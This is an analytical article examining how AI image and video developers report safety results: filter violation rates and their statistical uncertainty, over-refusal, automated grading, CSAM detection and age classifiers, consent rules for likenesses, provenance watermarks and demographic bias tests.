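OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits an experiment that gives the same prompts to two systems. The test compares how many prompts got better with how many got worse, leaving out those with the same outcome on both systems. It gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. If six prompts change and all six improve, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%, which is below the usual 5% limit. If five change and all improve, it is 6.3%, so fewer than six changed prompts cannot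 give a significant result.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, so the counts in this table are inferences from its percentages. Each count is the smallest that reproduces all of OpenAI's rounded percentages in a category, but larger sets could also fit. For example, 2.56% is 1 in 39, and all the other extremism percentages also fit a set of 39 prompts.

| Category | Prompts (inferred) | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
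|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 2.07% (4) | 0.52% (1) | 1.04% (2) |
| Hate | 555 | 0.36% (2) | 0.36% (2) | 0.36% (2) |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 1.93% (9) | 0.64% (3) | 1.93% (9) |
| Extremism | 39 | 2.56% (1) | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) |
| Self-harm | 265 | 1.51% (4) | 1.13% (3) | 1.13% (3) |
| Political | 282 | 1.06% (3) | 0.35% (1) | 0.71% (2) |
| Abuse | 118 | 2.54% (3) | 1.69% (2) | 2.54% (3) |
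| Wrongdoing | 245 | 2.45% (6) | 2.86% (7) | 3.27% (8) |
| Other | 913 | 2.08% (19) | 1.64% (15) | 1.53% (14) |

If these counts are right, some impressive changes depend on very few images. The fall in extremism from 2.56% to zero is a difference of one image, and the three-quarters fall in unsafe sexual images is a difference of three. There is just as little evidence for the apparent increase in wrongdoing, which is one extra image for Sunburst and two for Flare.

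The overall rates of 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst are consistent with 51 and 34 unsafe images out of about 3,112 prompts. OpenAI would need roughly 7,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Sunburst may well be safer, but this test is too small to establish it.

The inferred counts also suggest that chance strongly affects which prompts get past the safeguards. If more than about nine prompts had produced unsafe images with both generators, a gap of 17 would have been statistically significant. So most of the prompts that got through with one generator must have failed with the other. Someone who can retry therefore has better odds than the table suggests. A prompt that gets through 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once in 50 independent attempts.

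### The filters' share of the work

Some of the other changes in the Images 2.5 results are statistically significant. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts, up from 75.2% for Images 2.0, and the filters blocked 21.9%, down from 23.1%. OpenAI didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so one or two of its twelve significant results could be due to chance, but all twelve are in the same direction. The new models themselves seem to avoid harmful content slightly more often.

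OpenAI marks both "Safe Generation" and "Unsafe Generation Blocked" as "higher is better", which is confusing because the three outcomes add up to 100%. If a model makes more safe pictures, the filters have less to block, so the fall in blocking does not mean that safety got worse.

Dividing the blocked images by all the unsafe ones gives an estimate of the filters' recall, which varies much more than the violation rates do. For sexual prompts, Sunburst produced a safe image only about a tenth of the time, and the filters stopped 89.1 / (89.1 + 0.52), or 99.4%, of the rest. For wrongdoing prompts, it produced a safe image 86.9% of the time, but the filters stopped only 10.2 / (10.2 + 2.86), or 78%, of the rest.

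This calculation assumes that every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe image. The column's name implies this, but OpenAI's definition covers any prompt its moderation blocked. The wrongdoing estimate is also based on only about 32 images. Still, it suggests where OpenAI's filters have the most room to improve, which the overall 1.09% does not show.

### Why does Images 2.0 have two scores?

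Images 2.0 let through unsafe images for about 0.9% of the test, according to the figures in its own card, but the newer card puts the figure at 1.64%. Nothing in either card suggests that the product became almost twice as dangerous.

The two tests may have used the same prompts, since the newer percentages fit a total of 3,112. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap between the results. It could have changed the grader, the policy or the filters between the tests, or run the model with different settings. Random variation alone is an unlikely cause, because 27 and 51 unsafe images are quite far apart.

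OpenAI tested the old generator again alongside Images 2.5 and found that the new one was not worse, although its 1.09% is higher than the 0.9% in the older card. If two tests of one product by the same company can differ this much, comparing figures from companies with different prompts, policies and graders is of very little use.

### What Sora's scores leave out

OpenAI's first Sora system card reports an "accuracy" for nudity and suggestive content of 97.25% at input and 97.59% after the output checks. These figures are recall, and the card gives no over-refusal rate for this category.

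OpenAI puts the number of violating samples at "~200 per category", but the two scores differ by only 0.34 percentage points, less than the 0.5 points that one sample in 200 would represent. The smallest set that fits both scores has 291 samples, of which 8 passed the input checks and 7 also passed the output checks. If OpenAI used that set, checking the finished videos stopped only one more sample. The output filters may still work well in general, because they were tested only on the few samples that the input filters had missed.

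OpenAI published two measures for Sora 2. "Not_unsafe" is the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless videos that they allowed.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
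| Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the policy | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

OpenAI made the test videos with Sora 2's helpful-only version, so these scores don't reflect the ordinary model's refusals. Both measures also apply "at output", after any prompt filters have run. The filters missed 3.96% of unsafe sexual videos, but the share of forbidden requests that would have succeeded in the real app could be much lower. That share can't be calculated without knowing how often the ordinary model produced an unsafe video and how many requests the prompt filters stopped.

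The filters had the highest recall and the most over-refusal for self-harm, as one would expect from a strict threshold. But they did better on both measures for sexual videos with a real person's likeness than for those without. Perhaps the rule is easier to apply, since sexual content that uses someone's likeness without consent is never acceptable, while OpenAI has to decide how explicit videos of fictional adults can be.

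The card mentions "thousands" of prompts but doesn't divide them by category, so the two decimal places are misleading. A score of 96.04% could come from as few as 101 unsafe videos with 4 missed, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. With 1,000 videos, the interval would be about 95% to 97%.

### How the source of the prompts changes the result

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on three sets of prompts in 2025, and the results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Each cell gives the figure for the filters alone, then the figure for the filters plus refusals by the chat model.

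| Source of the prompts | Unsafe results | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| "Real-world scenarios" | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

With the full safety stack, the system wrongly refused fewer than 1 in 100 acceptable requests in the realistic prompts, compared with about 1 in 7 acceptable requests from the red-teamers.

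OpenAI probably either tested mostly sensitive requests or calculated the 6.8% unsafe rate for realistic prompts only from requests that should have been blocked. If the rate applied to all ordinary requests, about one ChatGPT picture in 15 would have violated OpenAI's policy. It would also be strange if realistic prompts produced forbidden images more often than prompts from people trying to break the system. OpenAI says the examples come from different safety categories and represent production use, but it doesn't give the number of examples or the mix of categories.

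OpenAI reports a score of 0.999 for 25 human-written requests for illicit instructions. If each request were graded once as pass or fail, the score could be 0.96 or 1, but nothing in between. OpenAI may have averaged many runs or used a grader that gives partial scores. The test still has only 25 examples, and reporting the score to three decimal places doesn't make it more reliable.

### What happens when violations are rare?

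Sora 2's figures for sexual content without a real person's likeness are close to 96% recall and 4% over-refusal. How a filter with those rates affects users depends mostly on how many requests are forbidden. The example below applies such a filter to a million requests under three invented traffic mixes.

| Requests that would produce a violation | Violations blocked | Violations shown | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
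|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 211,200 | 8,800 | 31,200 | 87% |
| 1% | 9,600 | 400 | 39,600 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 960 | 40 | 39,960 | 2% |

The 22% row resembles the test of Images 2.0, where most blocks would be justified. If only one request in 1,000 would produce a violation, the same filter wrongly blocks more than 40 people for each violation it stops. In general,

precision = r · v / (r · v + f · (1 − v)),

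where r is recall, v is the share of requests that would produce a violation and f is the over-refusal rate. When v is small, f has an enormous effect.

Real filters probably block fewer people by mistake than this, because over-refusal rates measured on borderline requests are higher than those in everyday use. At the 0.4% rate from GPT-4o's realistic prompts, the filter in the last row would wrongly block about 4,000 people instead of 40,000, and its precision would rise to 19%. Recall could also be higher in practice, because most people who ask for forbidden pictures haven't planned how to get past a filter.

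Even a tiny violation rate can mean a lot of harmful content. Forty unsafe images per million requests is 0.004%, but at that rate a service that handled 100 million requests a day would produce 4,000 unsafe images a day. To estimate the real number, outsiders would need to know what share of actual requests are forbidden, and none of OpenAI's cards discussed here reports that share.

### Can a model grade the images?

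Automated grading makes it possible to judge thousands of images, but the figures then depend on the grader. For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran its grader ten times per image with a high level of reasoning and used the consensus, which it doesn't define. If all ten judgements had to find a violation, many borderline violations would count as safe, more than if a majority was enough.

Repeating the judgement corrects most random mistakes. If each judgement had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, six or more of the ten would be wrong for only about one image in 7,000. But repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, such as failing to recognise an obscure hate symbol.

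The most worrying mistakes are those that the grader and the filters share. If neither detects the symbol, the image counts as safe and is left out of the recall calculation. If the grader wrongly passed 1% of the 2,427 images it labelled harmless, and the filters missed those too, that would add 24 unsafe images to the 27 OpenAI found, nearly doubling the total. If the grader instead labelled a harmless image unsafe and the filters correctly allowed it, OpenAI would count it as a miss, which would make the filters look worse than they are.

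Checking a sample by hand would show how large these problems are. *Imagen 3* describes this kind of check for picture quality, in which Google compared automatic metrics with people's judgements of which of two images fitted a prompt better. The best metric agreed with people 80% of the time, and another 73.3%. These two metrics agreed with each other about 72% of the time, and when they did, they matched the human judgement in 94.4% of cases. CLIP, a popular metric, usually ranked the generators in the wrong order.

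Those numbers don't apply to safety, where a grader judges one image against a written policy. The method would still work, and a second grader built differently from the first would help identify doubtful cases. OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that automated labels may contain errors, but neither of its 2026 cards discussed here reports how often the grader agrees with people.

### Google's comparisons without rates

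Google usually describes safety relative to an earlier model. According to the Imagen 3 report, the model had fewer total violations than Imagen 2 in its assurance evaluation, and each policy area either improved or stayed within the margin of error. The report gives neither the rates nor the margin, so total violations could have fallen from 20% to 18% or from 1% to 0.1%.

The video reports are similar. Google found "low violation rates" for Veo 2, and for Veo 3 it mentions violations and fixes but gives no rate. Google DeepMind's model card *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) states its safety results in one sentence, which reports no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1. For quality, the card reports that graders preferred the new model's text-to-video clips to those of Veo 3.1 Fast 54.6% of the time over 1,000 prompts, and its image-to-video clips 47.2% of the time over 646 prompts.

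"No regression" is a weak claim without numbers, including the size of the test, because a small test can easily miss a serious regression. If Google used 200 prompts, for example, a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2% would increase the expected number of violations from two to four, which is well within chance.

The contrast between quality and safety reporting is even clearer for still images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) rates the model 1,073 ± 5 for overall preference, against 1,047 ± 5 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5, and gives similar margins for eight other measures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) compares up to ten model versions on 13 measures. Both cards describe the types of safety test but give no results.

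The Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card refers readers to the underlying language model for more safety details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, including −3.1% for text-to-text safety and −2.3% for image-to-text safety. But these tests cover written answers, so they don't show how often the image generator makes a forbidden picture. The card also gives no starting values for these changes, so it is unclear how many violations remained. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* warns that the company has improved its evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, so readers can't add up the changes from card to card.

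Because Google leaves out absolute rates, readers can't check its claims about its own models. There is still a reasonable case for omitting them. Readers could easily mistake a rate from adversarial prompts for the risk in everyday use, and journalists might rank companies by numbers that aren't comparable, since a company that wrote harder tests would look worse than one that wrote easy ones. Google could address the first problem as OpenAI does, by explaining that its test doesn't represent normal traffic.

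### What would make the figures comparable?

The easiest improvement would be to publish counts. If OpenAI had written "4 of 193" instead of "2.07%", readers could calculate the uncertainty without first having to work out the size of the test.

A developer should also report over-refusal alongside violations, from the same version of the product. Ideally, it would test over-refusal on two sets of acceptable requests, one of borderline cases and one of ordinary use, because GPT-4o's results differed so much between them. It would also help to separate the model's behavior from the filters' effects, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0, and to run each prompt several times to show how often repeated attempts succeed.

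Comparing companies is harder, because someone would have to run the same prompts on each product at about the same time, with the same number of attempts and the same grader, and check a sample of the grades by hand. They would also have to keep the prompts secret. An outside organisation is the obvious candidate, since companies are unlikely to trust a competitor's test set.

The tester would also need its own definition of harm. Suppose one company allows caricatures of politicians and another forbids them. If the tester judges each product by its own company's policy, the stricter company can have a higher violation rate even when both products make the same pictures. A shared standard would solve this, but companies might reasonably object to some of its rules. If the tester published its rules and separate results for each type of content, readers could ignore the categories whose rules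 they disagree with.

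## How do the reports protect real people and children?

OpenAI's results tables for Sora 2 and Images 2.5 have rows for violence and self-harm, but none for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Sora 2 card refers readers to the first Sora card, from December 2024, for details of OpenAI's safeguards against CSAM. That card describes three kinds of check: matching uploads against known abuse images, classifying uncatalogued images, and estimating whether a person is under 18.

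### Matching known images

Matching relies on hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole code. Child-safety tools therefore often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for one commercial tool, explains that the software hashes each upload and compares the hash with an index of known CSAM. The software returns every match with a "distance", which is small if the two images are nearly the same.

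OpenAI used Safer, a tool from the US nonprofit Thorn, to check all images and videos uploaded to Sora for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting system. It also matched uploads against material its own child safety team had flagged. Some business customers could have CSAM scanning removed if they met "rigorous criteria", which the card doesn't list.

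Hash matching can recognise only images that someone has already found and hashed. It can stop a user from uploading a known abuse photo to Sora, but it's of little use against a new image that the generator makes.

### Classifiers for new material

A classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar image is abusive. OpenAI used Thorn's classifier on Sora uploads. Like OpenAI, Runway combines hash matching with a classifier, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market, and most platforms that name an outside supplier use Thorn or Google.

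In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), free to approved organisations, and published the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises the main results. OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. Precision would rise from 20% to about 38%, and reviewers would see about 320 harmless images instead of 800.

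Two companies that tried it early reported figures that are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal, which hosts generators for other businesses, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, and precision also depends on how much abuse material a company's users upload.

Classifiers make mistakes, so someone has to check what they flag. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a group that makes free moderation software, explains that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

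More platforms may soon need such a tool. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to look for both new and known CSAM in publicly shared content. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

### Estimating age

OpenAI did not want Sora to animate ordinary photos of children, such as school photos, which a CSAM classifier should not flag. It therefore built another classifier to predict whether an image showed someone under 18 or a caption referred to a minor. OpenAI blocked Sora from turning an image into a video if this classifier detected a realistic child in it, but allowed non-sexual cartoons and drawings of children.

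The Sora card reports a test on almost 5,000 images. In this table, the second-to-last column is calculated from the card's counts, and the last column shows the accuracy OpenAI reported.

| Images | Number | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Correct, from counts | Correct, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
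| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.24% | 69.24% |
| Total | 4,974 | 1,921 | 3,053 | | |

The classifier recognised 1,555 of the 1,589 realistic children, a recall of 97.86%. It flagged 1,921 images in all, so its precision was 1,555 / 1,921 = 80.95%.

OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracies for the two groups of adults. The counts give 97.37% for realistic adults and 99.27% for fictitious ones, while the card lists 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones. (The 0.01-point difference looks like a rounding error.) The swap doesn't affect recall or precision, but it makes the classifier look better on realistic adults than it was. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of them, not the 0.7% that the card's figure implies.

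The precision figure understates how well the classifier separated real children from real adults, because 323 of its 366 false alarms were cartoon or otherwise fictitious children. On realistic images alone, precision was 97.7% (1,555 of 1,591). Blocking a harmless cartoon inconveniences an animator, but it is a much less serious mistake than animating a photo of a real child.

Almost a third of the test images showed realistic children, which is probably a much larger share than in ordinary uploads. If 1 in 100 uploaded photos showed a child and the rest showed real adults, then out of every 10,000 photos, the same error rates would flag about 98 photos of children and 260 of adults. Nearly three quarters of the refusals would be mistakes.

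The card doesn't break down the results by the children's ages either. A 17-year-old is much harder to tell from an adult than a toddler is. If most of the 34 missed children were older teenagers, recall for that group could be well below 97.86%. Even when Sora failed to identify a child as a minor, it still checked uploads for CSAM and finished videos for sexual content.

### Racial errors

OpenAI acknowledges in the Sora card that age-prediction models can have racial biases. Its example is a model that systematically underestimates the age of people from some groups, which would lead Sora to reject more photos of adults from those groups. Overestimating age is more dangerous, because the system would treat a child as an adult. The card gives no results by race, so readers can't tell whether Sora's classifier made either mistake more often for some groups.

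OpenAI's 2026 CSAM classifier card shows worrying differences by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. The share it missed was 2.5 to 4 times as high for Black children as for the other groups.

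The cause of the gap in OpenAI's results is unclear. To recognise CSAM, a classifier has to classify both the person as a child and the image as sexual, and errors in either step could contribute. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined the second step in three other filters. These filters wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities, and their errors also varied with skin tone. But because the filters are different, their errors don't explain OpenAI's results.

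Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap. Other makers of CSAM classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers are better. The researchers also warn that the effect on children depends on whether the test images resemble real cases, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. Their praise for OpenAI is reasonable, but a platform that uses the classifier still needs to know that it may miss more than a third of the abuse images of Black children.

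### Abuse images in training data

CSAM can also get into a generator's training data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding it in LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.85 billion captions and links to images on the web. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train several generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

Opening suspicious images could have meant possessing illegal material, so Thiel used LAION's own scores for unsafe content to select likely links, checked the images against hashes of known CSAM, and sent others to organisations with the authority to examine them. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and hash matching finds only known images.

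LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that child-protection groups and the Stanford researchers had helped identify. These made up about one link in 2.6 million, so a developer who checked a few thousand images by hand would almost certainly have found none of them. Around the same time, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

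In April 2024, OpenAI and several other AI companies also adopted child-safety principles developed with Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. They agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data, remove new AI-generated CSAM from their platforms and report on their progress every year. But a model trained without CSAM can still generate it by combining what it learned from separate legal images.

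### Why the law limits testing

Red-teamers test most safeguards by trying to make the generator produce forbidden content, but for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a successful test could be a crime. US federal law bans producing or possessing CSAM, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from photos of a real child, and has no general exception for companies testing their own products.

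This probably explains the missing row in the Sora 2 table. OpenAI tested the filters for the other categories on unsafe videos it had generated, but it could not lawfully generate child sexual abuse videos for the same purpose. The first Sora card mentions red-teaming "in compliance with legal restrictions", and OpenAI's Images 2.5 card mentions "multiple evaluation stacks" for high-risk categories involving minors. Neither card reports how well the product resists requests for CSAM.

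Developers have to rely on less direct tests. They can check whether the system refuses a forbidden request before generating anything, or test an age classifier on ordinary photos, as OpenAI did for Sora. They can also test separately whether a model produces nude adults and clothed children. If it produces both, the developer should assume that it could combine them, but the test doesn't show how often the filters would block such output.

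NCMEC can help with classifiers because it has lawful access to material from past cases. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI used access-controlled data from such cases to train and evaluate its 2026 classifier. With this data, OpenAI could measure how well the classifier recognises existing CSAM, but testing whether a generator can make new CSAM raises a different legal problem.

The United Kingdom has moved towards allowing that second kind of test. In November 2025, the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM. It attached the proposal to a bill that has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under the proposal, ministers still have to decide who may run the tests, and the government planned to have experts help design safeguards for them, so it is unclear when authorised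 testing will begin. The OpenAI cards discussed here don't mention any such tests.

### Whose consent counts?

For adults, the main question is usually whether the person in a picture agreed to it, which a filter can't determine from the picture itself. OpenAI changed how it handled consent several times over Sora's short history.

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 | Sora 2, March 2026 |
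|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photos of adults | Small group of users only | Restricted | Allowed if the user claims to have consent |
| Public figures | Safeguards to prevent their likeness | Blocked unless they opt in | Blocked unless they opt in |
| Photos of children | Rejected | Tighter limits on resulting videos | Allowed with the strictest limits |

The first Sora let only some users upload images or videos of people. Artists had told OpenAI that the feature was valuable, but the company wanted to see how people used it before opening it more widely. OpenAI monitored these users closely, and a separate filter checked for prompts meant to show someone in a harmful or misleading way.

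Sora 2 introduced "cameos", later renamed "characters", which let users record their face and voice and decide who could use them in videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that people could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that featured them, including other users' unpublished drafts. Seeing the drafts matters because an abusive video can do harm even if its maker shares it only with a few friends.

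Dead people couldn't give consent through this system, and the block on public figures didn't cover historical figures. After users made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him in October 2025 at his estate's request. It also let representatives of other recently deceased people ask it to exclude those people's likenesses, which left families responsible for making the request.

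OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced a larger change in March 2026. Users could now make videos from photos of friends and family after stating that everyone in the photo had consented. This made the feature much more useful to someone who wanted to animate a wedding photo, but the people in the photo no longer had to do anything, so an abusive former partner could lie about their consent.

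OpenAI partly compensated by limiting such videos more strictly than those made with characters. Unlike with the first Sora, it also let users animate photos of children and young-looking people, under the tightest limits. OpenAI closed Sora about five weeks later, so the public had little time to learn how well the new rules worked.

The 2026 image cards describe no comparable consent system. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 warns that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, and the Images 2.5 card repeats the warning almost word for word. Images 2.5 checks the photo and prompt together, which could stop a request to undress someone, the kind of abuse that made xAI's Grok notorious at the start of 2026. But when an edit looks harmless, this check can't establish whether the person in the photo agreed to it.

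The Images 2.5 results don't show how well this works for real people, since OpenAI counts fakes of them in the mixed category "Other". OpenAI's Sora 2 card was more useful because it gave a separate score for sexual videos with a real person's likeness.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools. If even one in every million were a harmful fake of a real person, that would be 4,000 harmful fakes a week.

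### Sora's election filter

A fake video can also harm people who don't appear in it, for example by misleading voters. Sora used a language model to check prompts, uploads and other inputs for signs that someone wanted to make deceptive election content, and blocked the video if this filter flagged anything. OpenAI reports that the filter had 98.23% recall and 88.80% precision on about 500 synthetic prompts.

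The card doesn't say how many of the prompts were deceptive, so readers can't work out how often the filter wrongly flags acceptable prompts, which matters to anyone making political satire or a campaign video. The smallest counts that fit both percentages are 113 deceptive prompts, of which the filter caught 111, and 14 false alarms. If the set had exactly 500 prompts, the other 387 would be acceptable, and the filter would have wrongly flagged 3.6% of them. But 226 deceptive prompts and 28 false alarms fit equally well, and the filter would then have wrongly flagged 10.2% of the acceptable prompts.

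The recall figure comes from synthetic prompts, which may state the deception more openly than a real propagandist would. It also leaves out false claims that someone adds only when posting the video, which no filter can catch. Outside researchers have tried to make election fakes with several image generators, and their results are a better guide to this problem than synthetic prompts alone.

### What provenance signals survive

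Because filters can't catch this kind of deception, developers also use three main kinds of signal to try to help viewers recognise AI-made content after it spreads.

C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can identify the program that made the file and any later edits. It also contains a hash of the content, so a viewer's software can check whether someone has changed the file without updating the record. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites remove metadata when users upload a picture.

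A visible watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. People can crop it out or paint over it, so Sora's watermark moved around the frame. Websites offering to remove the Sora 2 watermark still appeared soon after launch. A visible watermark can also interfere with legitimate work. After artists complained, OpenAI let paying users of the first Sora download videos without the watermark, although the files kept their C2PA records.

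OpenAI also loosened its rules on visible watermarks for Sora 2. At launch, it said that all outputs had one. By March 2026, it said only that "many" did, although videos made from photos of people always had one when shared.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, changes pixels slightly, in ways that people can't see but a detector can recognise. OpenAI adds it to pictures from Images 2.5, alongside C2PA, to make the signals harder to lose. Google designed SynthID to survive common changes such as compression and moderate cropping, but heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another image model can still destroy it.

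| | Screenshot | Website removes metadata | Cropping | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | Lost | Lost | Stays valid only if the editing program updates it | Anyone with suitable software |
| Visible watermark | Survives | Survives | May be lost | Anyone |
| SynthID | Usually survives | Survives | Usually survives if enough of the picture remains | Anyone with access to a detector |

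This table describes how the methods generally behave. The Images 2.5 card doesn't report how often a detector finds SynthID after any of these changes, or how often it wrongly finds the mark in an ordinary photo. Both rates would help a newsroom, just as recall and precision help someone judging a filter.

OpenAI also had internal search tools that could trace a video or its sound back to Sora. These could work on a copy that had lost its C2PA record and visible watermark, but they were meant for OpenAI's investigators, so a person who found a suspicious video couldn't use them.

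A picture with no signal may still be fake, because someone may have removed the signal or used an open-weight generator that never added one. A person might also have used ChatGPT only to brighten a genuine photo, so finding a signal doesn't prove that the whole scene is fake.

### When a label doesn't help

Provenance signals can help if the harm comes from a false belief. A voter who learns that a video of a candidate is fake may ignore it. But if classmates pass around a fake nude of a teenager, it is humiliating even if everyone knows it is fake. A "made with AI" label doesn't give the teenager any control over who sees the picture, and it doesn't stop a blackmailer from threatening to publish it.

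AI-generated CSAM remains abusive even when it is clearly labeled as artificial. Knowing that an image may be artificial can still help investigators find children in immediate danger. OpenAI's 2026 classifier gives a separate signal that an image may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI describes this as a first for a widely available tool. Investigators would have to use the signal carefully, because an AI-generated image can show a real child's face, and that child may need help too.

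## How do developers measure bias in how people are shown?

A request for "a photo of a surgeon" doesn't specify the surgeon's gender, age or skin colour, so the generator has to fill them in. If it almost always draws a white man, each picture can be acceptable on its own while the set is skewed. A filter that checks one picture at a time can't detect this, so developers generate many pictures and count how often different genders, ages and skin colours appear.

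In the standard test, the developer writes prompts that name an occupation but no demographic group, then generates many pictures from each prompt. Software then classifies the apparent gender, age and skin tone of the people in the pictures. Google classifies skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

### Imagen 3 and 140 professions

Google's assurance group generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. *Imagen 3* compares the results with those of the previous model.

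| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monk skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Monk skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Monk skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Monk skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Perceived women | 30% | 36% |
| Perceived women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| Perceived men who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

Imagen 3 was less skewed on every measure, but people with the darkest skin still appeared in only about 42 of the 14,000 images. It also drew women as young much more often than men, a difference that separate totals for gender and age would not show. That gap had narrowed only from 30 percentage points to 26.

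The gender percentages leave out images where the classifier's confidence was low, and Google doesn't report how many there were. It also gives no results for individual professions, so readers can't tell whether the additional women were shown as surgeons or as receptionists.

### Prompts that always give the same kind of person

An overall percentage can look fair even if a generator follows every stereotype. For example, if it always draws doctors as men and nurses as women, a test with equal numbers of doctor and nurse prompts would produce a 50:50 split between men and women.

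Google therefore used another measure in a separate development test with generic prompts for people. It measured the share of prompts with "homogeneous outputs", meaning that every image for the prompt fell into the same category. For gender, this share dropped from 50.0% with Imagen 2 to 15.5% with Imagen 3. It dropped from 25.9% to 19.7% for skin tone and from 36.2% to 25.9% for age.

The improvement for gender is smaller than it looks. The overall share of women in this test rose only from 32.7% to 37.5%, and a prompt stops counting as homogeneous as soon as one image differs from the rest. The result therefore depends on how many images the tester generates per prompt, which Google doesn't state for this test. If a generator draws a woman 10% of the time, the chance that all the images show the same gender is 59% with 5 images, 12% with 20 and almost zero with 100.

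For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and reported the share of prompts that produced more than one demographic category. These are the results for prompts asking for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person".

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived men | 86% | 79% |
| Perceived white | 90% | 67% |
| Perceived Black | 0% | 19% |
| Perceived East Asian | 7% | 2% |
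| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% |

More than half of the prompts still produced the same gender all 20 times. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics, but East Asian people appeared less often. A measure of overall variety doesn't capture that change.

OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the categories. With two genders and a share p of men, it is

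H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. If GPT-4o had drawn 79% men for every prompt, H would have been 0.74. OpenAI reported 0.27, apparently an average over prompts. The women must therefore have been concentrated in certain prompts, as they would be if the model drew mostly male doctors and mostly female nurses.

### The same test for Veo

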